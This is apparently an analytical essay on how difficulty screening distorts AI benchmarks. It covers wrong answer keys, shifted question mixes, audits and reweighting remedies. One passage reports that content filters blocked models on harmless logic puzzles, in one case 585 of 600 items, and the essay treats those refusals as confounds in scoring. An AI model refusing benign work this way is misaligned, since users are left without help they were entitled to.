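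Three stronger models also answered the questions without seeing the labels. Their majority answers agreed with the stored labels for 88.7% of the pairs that the small model had passed, but for only 45.6% of those it had failed. Some of the disagreement probably came from the stronger models' own mistakes, since they may find the same questions hard as the small model does. The human check makes it unlikely that such mistakes explain most of the gap.

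In coding benchmarks, hidden tests take the place of an answer key. The model gets a description of a software problem, writes a fix, and passes if the tests pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub, to find tests that reject correct fixes. One test, for example, called a private function that the problem description never mentioned. Their audit had three main steps:

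1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared each condition in the tests with the problem description, without knowing how often models solved the task.
2. For each suspicious condition, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed from the official fix on the point in question.
3. The agents ran the tests on the alternative fix. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered a reasonable reading of the description.

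Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had such an error. The researchers then compared errors with difficulty in a sample of 512 tasks, measuring difficulty by eight attempts from a 9-billion-parameter model. In this comparison they left out errors they could repair by adding a missing requirement to the description.

| Evidence that the tests reject correct fixes | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved |
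|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 74% | 20% |
| Only errors confirmed by both kinds of model | 68% | 13% |
| Human labels from another project | 61% | 21% |

The human labels matter most here because, without them, the audit's verdicts depend on what two families of models rate as reasonable. The labels cover the wider pool that the sample came from, and the gap is still large there.

Repairing the descriptions gave more direct evidence. After Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirements, the small model solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. It showed no average gain when retested on unchanged tasks. Adding a single sentence raised one task from zero successes to seven. The extra text might also have made the tasks easier, although the researchers used two models to check that it didn't reveal the solution.

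The tests also had the opposite flaw of accepting wrong fixes. At least 26% of the distinct passing fixes in one set of audited tasks were wrong, and these errors were common at every level of difficulty. A difficulty screen wouldn't collect them in the same way, because a test that accepts wrong fixes makes a task look easier.

SWE-Gym is a training set, and a frontier model would solve many of the tasks that the small model failed. By the formula, that would probably increase the share of unsolved tasks that have bad tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, which found that most of the tasks models often fail have tests that may reject valid solutions.

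### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The review process for Humanity's Last Exam could easily miss a wrong answer key. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a question's whole rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to spot an ambiguous question, but it is very little time to check a research-level derivation.

The Humanity's Last Exam organizers later estimated from their own audits that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

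In response, the organizers commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts review each question and what counts as an error. The organizers also note that some questions draw on contributors' direct research experience, which a literature search might not confirm.

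The largest audit came from Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 that they verified without changes;
- 1,143 that they revised and then verified;
- 689 that they left as uncertain.

Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale, and several frontier models attempted the question eight times. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and models generated more proposals. Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decisions at both stages.

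More than 27% of the exam may have been sound, because some revisions changed only the rationale, which has no effect on a model's score, and others fixed notation. Many of the uncertain questions were in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team couldn't determine whether the answer was correct.

Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asked what share the target would accept if both were the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware can make the two sets of probabilities differ slightly. The revised key is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the original could be defended in practice. The question's wording seems to be at least as much of a problem as its key.

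The revision raised most models' scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on those whose problem or answer had changed. For most models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so if the other questions contributed nothing, about 26% of the text-only questions had a change that could affect scores. This share is a better figure to compare with the other audits than the total number of revisions.

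The same share makes it possible to estimate how each model did on the questions whose problem and answer stayed the same.

| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, revised version | Other questions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

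The changed questions looked much harder than the rest before revision, but afterward they were easier than the rest, particularly for the weaker models. One would expect this if many of them were fairly easy questions that had passed the original screen only because their keys were wrong.

But the revision process could produce the same pattern. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were flawed and how to fix them. If this biased the reviewers toward answers that models tend to give, scores would rise even where the original key was right. The results fit both explanations. There is no sign that the revision favored Alibaba's own models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about the same as its competitors, and the models' ranking barely changed. Still, the evidence would be stronger if the auditor didn't develop models and the reviewers didn't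 see models' answers.

None of these audits measured how much the original screen increased the error share, because they didn't check the rejected questions. About 19% of the logged attempts passed the model screen. If that screen alone produced a 15.4% error share, the formula implies that the error rate among the submissions could have been as low as 2.9% ($0.154 \times 0.19$). This calculation is rough, because authors submitted several versions of some questions and human reviewers removed many others afterward.

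Wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of failures as scores rise. The best model scores 54.8%, so it fails 45.2% of the questions. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches them, about a third of its failures are on questions with wrong keys.

### FrontierMath and the difficulty of checking hard problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours, and some would take days. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it considered most of the flags valid. Human review followed, and the new version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).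 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on the harder Tier 4. The announcement gives no earlier scores. The clearest before-and-after figures for one model come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, which says that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%.

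The corrections probably don't explain that whole increase. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, so a score of 35.4% means about 18 correct answers. Epoch AI corrected 12 of these problems and removed 7. If all 18 correct answers were on the other 31 problems, and GPT-5.5 then solved all 12 corrected ones, its new score would be about 69%, slightly below the reported 72.5%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the other 31, it would score about 57%. Digital Applied notes that the two scores were reported at different times, so different settings and luck may account for part of the rise.

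Epoch AI says expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and its descriptions of the benchmark don't mention screening them against models. The 42% is therefore not evidence that screening for difficulty concentrates wrong answer keys. Hard problems can have more wrong keys without any screening, because authors make more mistakes on long arguments and few other people can check those arguments.

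The revision does little to support that explanation either, at least within FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrected or removed 38% of the problems in Tier 4, compared with 43% in the easier Tiers 1–3. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the difference could easily be chance, and they may have had more careful review to begin with. But if difficulty alone determined the error rate, one would expect Tier 4 to have clearly more errors. A better test would compare the answer keys of screened and unscreened problems from the same authors, which is possible only if the builder keeps the problems that models solved.

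## Which failures a screened benchmark over-represents

A difficulty screen changes what a benchmark measures even when every answer key is right. The screen keeps questions that models fail, so the kinds of question they fail more often make up a larger share of the finished benchmark than of the original pool. Questions with wrong answer keys become over-represented for the same reason.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. In 100 of them the model has to count objects in an image, and the other 900 are algebra problems. The screening model fails half of the counting questions and 2% of the algebra problems, so the screen keeps 50 of the first and 18 of the second. Counting goes from 10% of the pool to about 74% of the benchmark. In general, if kind $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the pool and the screen keeps a fraction $m_j$ of it, then

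$$\text{share of kind } j \text{ among survivors} = \frac{w_j m_j}{\sum_i w_i m_i}$$

Screening multiplies the odds of drawing a counting question rather than an algebra problem by the ratio of their survival rates. Counting questions survive 25 times as often here, so the odds rise from 1:9 in the pool to 25:9 in the benchmark.

The change of mix affects what later scores mean. Suppose each model gives the same answers on every run.

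| Later model | Score on the pool | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the screening model | 93.2% | 0% |
| Now solves every counting question | 98.2% | 74% |
| Now solves every algebra problem | 95.0% | 26% |
| Solves half of the missed counting questions but now fails 20% of the algebra | 79.5% | 37% |

The last model is much worse overall, but its benchmark score is 37 points higher than the screening model's. It fails 180 algebra problems, and the screen had already removed 162 of them.

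Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that keeping only the examples a model fails can leave a benchmark without skills that the task requires but the model already has. They called such filtering "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates examples around a few clusters of failure, whereas a valid test would cover the whole task.

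Changing the mix can also change which model comes first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports an experiment with 55 models and the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, six different models came first. A screen reweights tasks in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't measure a screen's effect because the subsets weren't selected by model failure.

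### What the failures have in common

The algebra problems left after difficulty filtering are probably not typical of the algebra problems in the original pool. They may need unusually long calculations or have confusing wording. A benchmark can therefore have the same subject labels as the pool but test different skills.

The table lists some kinds of failure that a screen can collect. Several of the examples come from Humanity's Last Exam or its submissions. The question about mugs comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of easy questions.

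| Cause of failure | Example | What could raise the score without better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | How many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports | Web search |
| Weak image perception | How many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them | Better image processing |
| Long calculation without tools | A hyperfactorial (which reviewers rejected) | Running code |
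| Trick wording | A question that assumes something false | Training on similar tricks |
| Output format | A list of every closed syllable in a Hebrew verse | Partial credit or clearer instructions |
| Refusal | A harmless puzzle that a content filter blocks | A different filter |

Some of these are legitimate things to test. The guidelines for Humanity's Last Exam explicitly allowed trivia, precise historical details and local customs. But a low score on those questions is a different finding from a low score on multi-step proofs.

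A builder usually can't tell from the grade alone which kind of failure occurred. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the grader for the finished exam had instructions to record "None" when a response contained no exact final answer, and to mark any ambiguous or non-equivalent answer as wrong. A refusal, an unfinished calculation and a wrong number therefore all score zero.

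One question can also require several skills. In one chess question from the exam, the model has to read a board, find a forced checkmate in two moves without moving Black's queens, and write the sequence in standard notation with White's move left out. Missing the checkmate is clearly a failure at chess, but a model could also misread the board, overlook the restriction or include White's move, and those errors are not clearly failures at chess.

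*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a guide to benchmark design, recommends checking whether failures correlate with some property other than the intended skill. This check matters more after screening. A flaw that affects 2% of questions can change the score on an unscreened test by at most two points, but those questions could make up a large share of the ones that remain after screening.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

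*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gives an extreme example of failures unrelated to the intended skill. It is a generated benchmark that hides a logic puzzle in invented letters, receipts and logbook notes. The model has to recover the hidden facts and take the action that the documents' rules require. In some versions the prompt states the question, in some the model has to work out the question, and in others the puzzle appears in formal notation. A program proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution, so wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the failures.

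Eisner ran 25 models on 600 items. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them, and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. On the 14 items the model answered, its F1 scores for recovering hidden facts ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. F1 combines the share of hidden facts a model finds with the share of its stated facts that are correct. Counting the missing answers as zeros gave the model an average of 0.023, the lowest of the 25.

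The last column below estimates each model's average on the items it answered, by dividing its total score by the number of answers.

| Model | Items answered | Average over all 600 | Average over answered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 600 | 0.966 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.96–1.00 |

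The last column doesn't rank the models fairly because the answered items are not a random sample. GPT-6 Astra's missing answers came from connection failures, which were most common on the hardest puzzles, so its 0.99 is probably too high. Claude Opus 5 also returned 35 responses in an invalid format, which presumably lowered its average. A program that only copies out the directly stated facts scores 0.737, so even a score of 0.91 includes a lot of credit for easy facts. Under the stricter measure, which requires every fact and the final action to be right, Fable 5.1 solved about 10 of its 14 puzzles. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the model can solve more than an occasional puzzle of this kind.

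Eisner did not select the puzzles by model failure, but the results show how such a screen could distort a benchmark. A builder who screened with Fable 5.1 and graded every missing answer as wrong would keep at least 586 of the 600 items, whatever their difficulty. Screening with Claude Opus 5 would be less obviously broken and perhaps more misleading. Its filter blocked all 120 items in formal notation but let through most of the prose items. Formal items are a fifth of the benchmark but about two thirds of the 176 blocked items, so a builder looking only at the grades might conclude that Opus 5 is bad at formal logic.

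Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. A test of a product's usefulness can reasonably count refusals as failures, because a user who needs the puzzle solved is left without a solution whether the model refuses or tries and fails. A test of reasoning shouldn't count them, so Eisner treats the affected scores as lower bounds.

### Writing questions for whatever fails

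So far the pool has been fixed. When authors can see how the models do, they can also change the pool.

In the example with counting and algebra, an author needs an average of two attempts to find a counting question that the model fails, but 50 to find an algebra problem that it fails. If each accepted question brings the same reward, an attempt at a counting question is worth 25 times as much as an attempt at an algebra problem. If authors respond by making half of their submissions counting questions, 250 counting questions and 10 algebra problems survive from 1,000 submissions, and counting makes up 96% of the benchmark instead of 74%.

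*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises two concerns about questions that people write to make a model fail. Adding many of them to a benchmark may overemphasize rare events, and the writers may focus on a few properties of the model, in effect "overfitting" their questions to it.

Humanity's Last Exam had some protection against this, because its reviewers could reject questions that every model failed. But question writers could earn prize money or co-authorship only for questions that the models failed. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a blog essay, asks whether the prizes encouraged questions that are obscure, convoluted or tricky for the sake of being hard, but it doesn't estimate how common such questions are.

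Google DeepMind is running a public contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest runs until December 15 and offers $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Winning entries may shape later versions of Humanity's First Exam. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the entries will provide little evidence of how common those weaknesses are, since contestants have no reason to submit questions that models answer correctly.

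### The subject mix of Humanity's Last Exam

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

| Subject | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

The blog essay questions whether this mix represents the frontier of human knowledge. It gives the contributors, the incentives and the preference for answers that a computer can verify as possible reasons for the large share of mathematics. It also suggests that the exam may favor the perspectives of English-speaking, Western universities. The exam had nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, and its sample questions cover subjects as varied as Biblical Hebrew and a Palmyrene inscription. But most contributors were academics or had graduate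 degrees, and they had to write in English. Local knowledge could enter the exam more easily if academics also studied it.

The exam's emphasis on mathematics was partly deliberate, so screening need not explain all of it. The organizers say they emphasize "world-class mathematics problems" to test deep reasoning that applies across many academic fields.

The rules on answers also shaped the mix before any model was tested. The organizers wanted short, easily verified answers and prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. A hard mathematics problem often has a number or a formula as its answer. A historian could ask for a date or a translation, but not for an explanation of why an empire collapsed. The exam would therefore lack open-ended questions even without the difficulty screen.

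The screen's own effect is harder to determine, and even its direction is unclear. If mathematics made up a third of the submissions, its questions would have had to survive screening and review about 1.4 times as often as the others to reach 41% of the final exam. If it made up half, they would have survived only about 0.7 times as often. Separating the causes would require knowing the subject mix at each stage, from the first submissions to the final exam.

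One of the screening models, o1, was built for long step-by-step reasoning, which probably helped it more with mathematics than with hummingbird anatomy and would have lowered the share of mathematics questions. The later removal of searchable questions probably raised that share slightly, since web search is better at finding a published fact than at solving a new problem. So the 41% is good evidence that the exam leans toward mathematics, but not that the models were weakest at mathematics.

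The blog essay's other main criticism, which doesn't depend on what caused the mix, concerns which jobs would suit a person who could answer most of the exam. That person looks promising as a financial analyst, software engineer or physics tutor, but less so as a fiction-writing partner or customer service agent. Even the first three jobs require communication, collaboration and dealing with poorly defined problems, which the exam doesn't test. This is a fair limit on what "expert-level" means here, and the organizers largely agree. They describe the exam as a test of structured academic problems and say that a high score alone would not suggest an ability to do autonomous research.

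### Easy questions chosen for surprising failures

Humanity's First Exam also selects for failure, but on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how reliably models answer such questions. They collected widely shared social-media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, and combined them with public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to build a pilot set of 500 prompts. They used this set to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill.

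A seed had to target a single skill and make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. Reviewers also checked each seed for three properties:

- simplicity, meaning that the task and the mistake are easy to explain;
- relatability, meaning that people can solve it with common sense or ordinary perception;
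- "shock value", meaning that a failure looks absurd in a model with such advanced abilities.

This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains a seed and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The rule about failures is much looser than in Humanity's Last Exam, because a question qualifies with just one error in 20 attempts. It still favors the kinds of question that models get wrong more often. If every model fails a question 10% of the time, the question has an 88% chance of qualifying ($1-0.9^{20}$). At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 18%.

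Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in four attempts on every family. But on the main measure, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and variations, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A family needs at least four correct answers to pass, and a model that is right 97% of the time on independent attempts gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. A model can therefore score in the mid-80s without being unusually sensitive to small changes in a question. The consistency measure is still useful because it makes a small error rate easier to see.

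Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. Rojas reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects.

The mix of prompts explains some of this concentration. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so 58% of errors would fall on image prompts if errors were spread evenly. If all the perception errors occurred on image prompts, the error rate per image prompt was at least about twice the rate per text prompt. The models did have more trouble with the images in this exam, but the difference is smaller than "73% of errors" might suggest.

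Even the factor of two applies only to questions that survived the selection. Suppose models make elementary mistakes with text and images equally often in ordinary use, but a miscounted row of mugs looks more absurd than a mistake in a paragraph. People would share more of the visual mistakes, and reviewers would be more likely to mark them as shocking. The exam could then make models look weaker on images than they are in ordinary use. The failure rate on all the candidate questions, including those no model got wrong, would help show how much this matters. Comparing the seeds with the three variations in each family would also help if the variations did not have to cause failures themselves, because selection should make the seeds look harder.

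Other evidence suggests that the weakness is real. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbolic ones. Choosing surprising questions seems unlikely to produce that difference by itself, although the comparison still uses the selected questions.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results on 161 questions about scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 (64%) correctly on all three attempts, even though the models could run code and use tools to inspect the images. Models often got a question wrong after inspecting the image at length. The questions require scientific interpretation as well as perception, so the other 36% can't all count as failures of perception.

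A third test provides weaker evidence. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows visual questions on which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. Nine matching answers are unlikely to be random slips. But Elorian, an AI company, picked these examples for display, so they don't show how often such failures happen. At least one answer key is also debatable. On a question about which side of a painting a traveler entered from, the models answered the lower left, and the key is the bottom edge.

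Together, these results make it likely that frontier models are less reliable with images than with text. But the 73% figure depends on how many image questions the builders included and which failures they found surprising, so the results don't support using it as the share of everyday mistakes that involve vision.

### What a test of current weaknesses can support

A screened benchmark can still be useful. A developer who already knows that a model can do algebra learns more from 50 failed counting questions than from another 900 algebra problems. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the low initial scores "were the point", because the organizers built the exam to measure what AI still couldn't do. Bowman and Dahl criticize screened benchmarks, but they also see a place for periodic competitions in which people search for each system's failures,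 alongside regular tests on conventional benchmarks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability its name suggests. It can also detect a particular improvement well while measuring broad capability poorly. In the counting example, a rise from 0% to 74% is strong evidence that a model has learned to count objects in images, but it should not be described as a 74-point rise in general ability.

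Builders and journalists encourage that mistake when they present a benchmark as a general test of intelligence. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Raji and colleagues, who called it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to frame a benchmark as general purpose. That is strong language for an exam whose creators state its limits, but names such as "Humanity's Last Exam" make the limits easy to forget.

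Screening removes most of what earlier models could do, so a model can score low without being weak overall, and a high score doesn't show that a model has kept those abilities. The share of failures in each category also doesn't show where a model fails most often in ordinary use, unless the builder knows the mix of categories in the original pool and how much of each survived the screen.

Error rates from such a test don't transfer to other tasks either, because the builders chose the questions partly because models sometimes fail them. Rojas suggests that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions could fail most multi-step tasks, because small errors accumulate. At 97% per step, the chance of completing a task without an error falls below half after 23 steps. But the 97% comes from the selected questions, and if the error rate on ordinary steps were 0.3%, it would take 231 steps.

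## Ways to correct, test and report the bias

Most remedies for the bias that a difficulty screen introduces depend on information about the questions that models solved. Builders often discard this information, so they should plan the remedies before running the screen.

### Keeping some of the solved questions

Suppose a screening model fails 200 of the 1,000 questions in a pool. The builder keeps those 200 and a random 100 of the other 800. Each of the 100 stands for eight solved questions, so it gets a weight of 8, while each failed question gets a weight of 1. If another model later solves 50 of the 200 and 95 of the 100, then

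$$\text{estimated pool score} = \frac{50 \times 1 + 95 \times 8}{1{,}000} = 81\%$$

On the failed questions alone, the same model scores 25%.

More generally, let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the builder keeps question $i$, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the new model solves it and 0 if not. For a pool of $N$ questions,

$$\text{estimated pool score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \frac{g_i}{\pi_i}$$

Averaged over all the random samples the builder might have drawn, this equals the score on the whole pool. It removes the screening model's handicap, and it also removes the effect of luck. On a fresh run, the screening model will solve some questions it missed through bad luck and miss some it solved through good luck, and the estimate counts both. A screen that drops every solved question sets $\pi_i$ to zero for those questions, and no weight can bring them back. (The same is true of questions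 outside a pass-rate window.)

The estimate of 81% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, because each miss among the 100 sampled questions lowers the estimate by 0.8 points. A plain random sample of 300 questions would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. A builder who cared only about the pool score would do better to keep about 100 failed questions and 200 solved ones, which lowers the standard error to about 1.2 points.

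Reweighting doesn't fix saturation. If the pool is easy for frontier models, their estimated pool scores will cluster near the top, so it makes sense to publish the score on the hard questions as well. Wrong answer keys also stay in the benchmark, though they count only in proportion to their share of the pool. The main extra work in this example is checking and running 100 more questions. The method needs a fixed pool, so it doesn't suit questions that people write to make the models fail.

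### Active testing

A builder can also give each question its own chance of selection. Active testing does this to estimate a model's performance from a small number of expert labels. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made it cheap enough for language models:

1. Show a surrogate model a few labeled examples, then have it estimate the probability of each possible answer to every question in the pool.
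2. Use those probabilities to predict how badly the model under test will do on each question.
3. Draw a question at random, with a higher chance for questions where the predicted loss is higher.
4. Get the correct answer from an expert and grade the model under test.
5. Repeat until the labeling budget runs out, then take a weighted average of the losses.

With $M$ draws from a pool of $N$ questions, the weight of draw $m$ is

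$$\text{weight} = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the drawn question's chance of selection at that point, divided by the average chance of the questions still in the pool. If all the remaining questions have equal chances, $r$ is 1 and so is the weight. For the first of 100 draws from 1,000 questions, a question with three times the average chance gets a weight of 0.40, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.1.

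Berrada and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 models with four text-classification tasks. Active testing lowered the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, so random sampling would need roughly one and a half times as many labels to do as well. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for testing a model ten times its size. Active testing also helped in most settings on MMLU, where the surrogates were much less accurate.

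One estimate failed badly on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, when the researchers used the same 70-billion-parameter model as both the surrogate and the model under test. They traced the failure to wrong labels. The surrogate was probably confident in the right answer to a mislabeled sentence, so it predicted almost no loss and gave the sentence a tiny chance of selection. If the sentence was selected anyway, its huge loss was multiplied by a huge weight.

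Removing the 136 sentences with the highest losses from a pool of 10,000 solved the problem. About two thirds of the 136 had wrong labels. But the researchers chose them by the tested model's own losses, so the other third probably included real failures, and deleting those makes the model look better than it is. Correcting the wrong labels instead would avoid this. Using active testing on a screened benchmark before auditing it is risky, because the benchmark can have many wrong answer keys on questions that models answer confidently.

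Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, mix in uniform random sampling so that every remaining question keeps a reasonable chance of being selected. If a tenth of the selection probability is uniform, no weight can exceed 10. To reduce the variation between questions, their method also uses predictions from a model that takes little compute, which gave more precise estimates on tabular and image tasks. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to questions with written answers. It measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers differ in meaning, which is closer to what a frontier benchmark needs.

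Active testing estimates one model's average over the pool, and a sample chosen for one model may be inefficient for another. The method is better suited to tracking a single model than to running a public leaderboard.

### Keeping screening models out of the ranking

The simplest way to avoid directly handicapping a ranked model is to screen questions only with models that won't be ranked. This has no drawback if suitable models exist, but the strongest models are usually the ones people most want to compare. Screening with older models leaves more questions that current models find easy, and it can still handicap newer models from the same developers.

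A builder who has saved every model's grade on every question can instead score each screening model on the questions that another one failed. In an earlier example, model A solved 70 of 100 questions, model B solved 60, and both solved 50. Keeping only the questions A failed put B ahead, 33% to 0%. Scoring each model on the other's failures puts A ahead, with 20 of 40 (50%) to B's 10 of 30 (33%).

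The order comes out right for any two models. If $a$ is the number of questions only A solves, $b$ the number only B solves, and $n$ the number neither solves, the two scores are

$$\frac{a}{a+n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{b}{b+n}$$

If $n > 0$, A's score is higher exactly when $a > b$, which is also when A solves more of the full pool. The size of the gap can still be misleading. The comparison needs no new model runs unless the builder stopped testing each question once one model solved it.

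With more models, the builder can make several versions of the benchmark, each with a different screening model, and compare the rankings. AutoBaxBuilder's two sets of scenarios, built with entirely different models, are an example. Some differences between the rankings will be due to chance. To estimate how much, the builder can randomly split one version in half and compare the models' rankings on the two halves.

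A test for selection bias has to repeat the selection step. Wang and colleagues removed each of the nine models behind Dynamic Boundary Evaluation in turn and estimated the difficulty of the prompts again. The order of difficulty barely changed (rank correlations of at least 0.978), and no removed model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 units, on a scale where one unit can raise a pass rate from 50% to 73%. This is good evidence that the difficulty scale is stable. But they selected the prompts only once, using all nine models, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of prompts depended on any one model.

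### Running the screening models again

After choosing the final questions, the builder should run each screening model on them again, with the same settings and grader, and publish both scores. For four models and 2,500 questions, this takes 10,000 attempts. A builder who has already drawn eight attempts per question can screen on four and use the other four as the fresh run.

Suppose a model scores 0% in the screen and 12% on a fresh run, and its successor scores 20%. The improvement is 8 points, but a reader who saw only the screening score would think it was 20. A large difference between the first model's screening and fresh scores also shows that the screen used too few attempts to identify the questions the model reliably fails.

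Fresh attempts don't remove the handicap for the models used in the screen. If they score 12% on the second run and an outside model scores 20%, the 8-point lead could come from greater ability, from the screen, or from both. Dropping the questions that the models solve on the second run would be another screen, and their new scores would again be partly due to bad luck.

### Designing an audit of the answer keys

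An audit should start with the questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. In *From Small to Large*, for example, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) flagged a medical exam question if twelve models all missed it and at least eight gave the same answer.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for wrong answer keys using existing evaluation results. It flagged 134 of MMStar's 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images because every readable answer from three models was the same wrong option. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Agreement is therefore a reason to check a key first, but it doesn't show that the key is wrong.

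The audit also needs a random sample of the other questions. Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, of which the models' answers flag 300. Experts check all 300 and find 150 errors. They also check a random 200 of the other 2,200 and find 10. Each of those 10 stands for 11 questions, so the estimated total is

$$150 + 10 \times 11 = 260$$

or 10.4% of the benchmark, with a margin of about 2.5 points. An audit of only the flagged questions would have found 150 errors, or 6%.

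A one-sided audit also favors the models whose answers it uses, because it finds errors in the answer key that lowered their scores but misses errors that gave them credit for wrong answers. With Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard, for example, accepting the corrected labels in addition to the original ones raised the best classifier's score by 8.0 points, compared with 1.0 point under the stricter scoring described earlier.

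*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided audit for some benchmarks. Of the 202 text-only questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, experts reviewed only the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They attributed 86 of those failures to flawed questions or answer keys, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions and ran the models again. The last two columns below show the scores converted to average numbers of correct answers.

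| Model | Score on 202 questions | Score on remaining 116 | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% | 95.0 | 87.8 |
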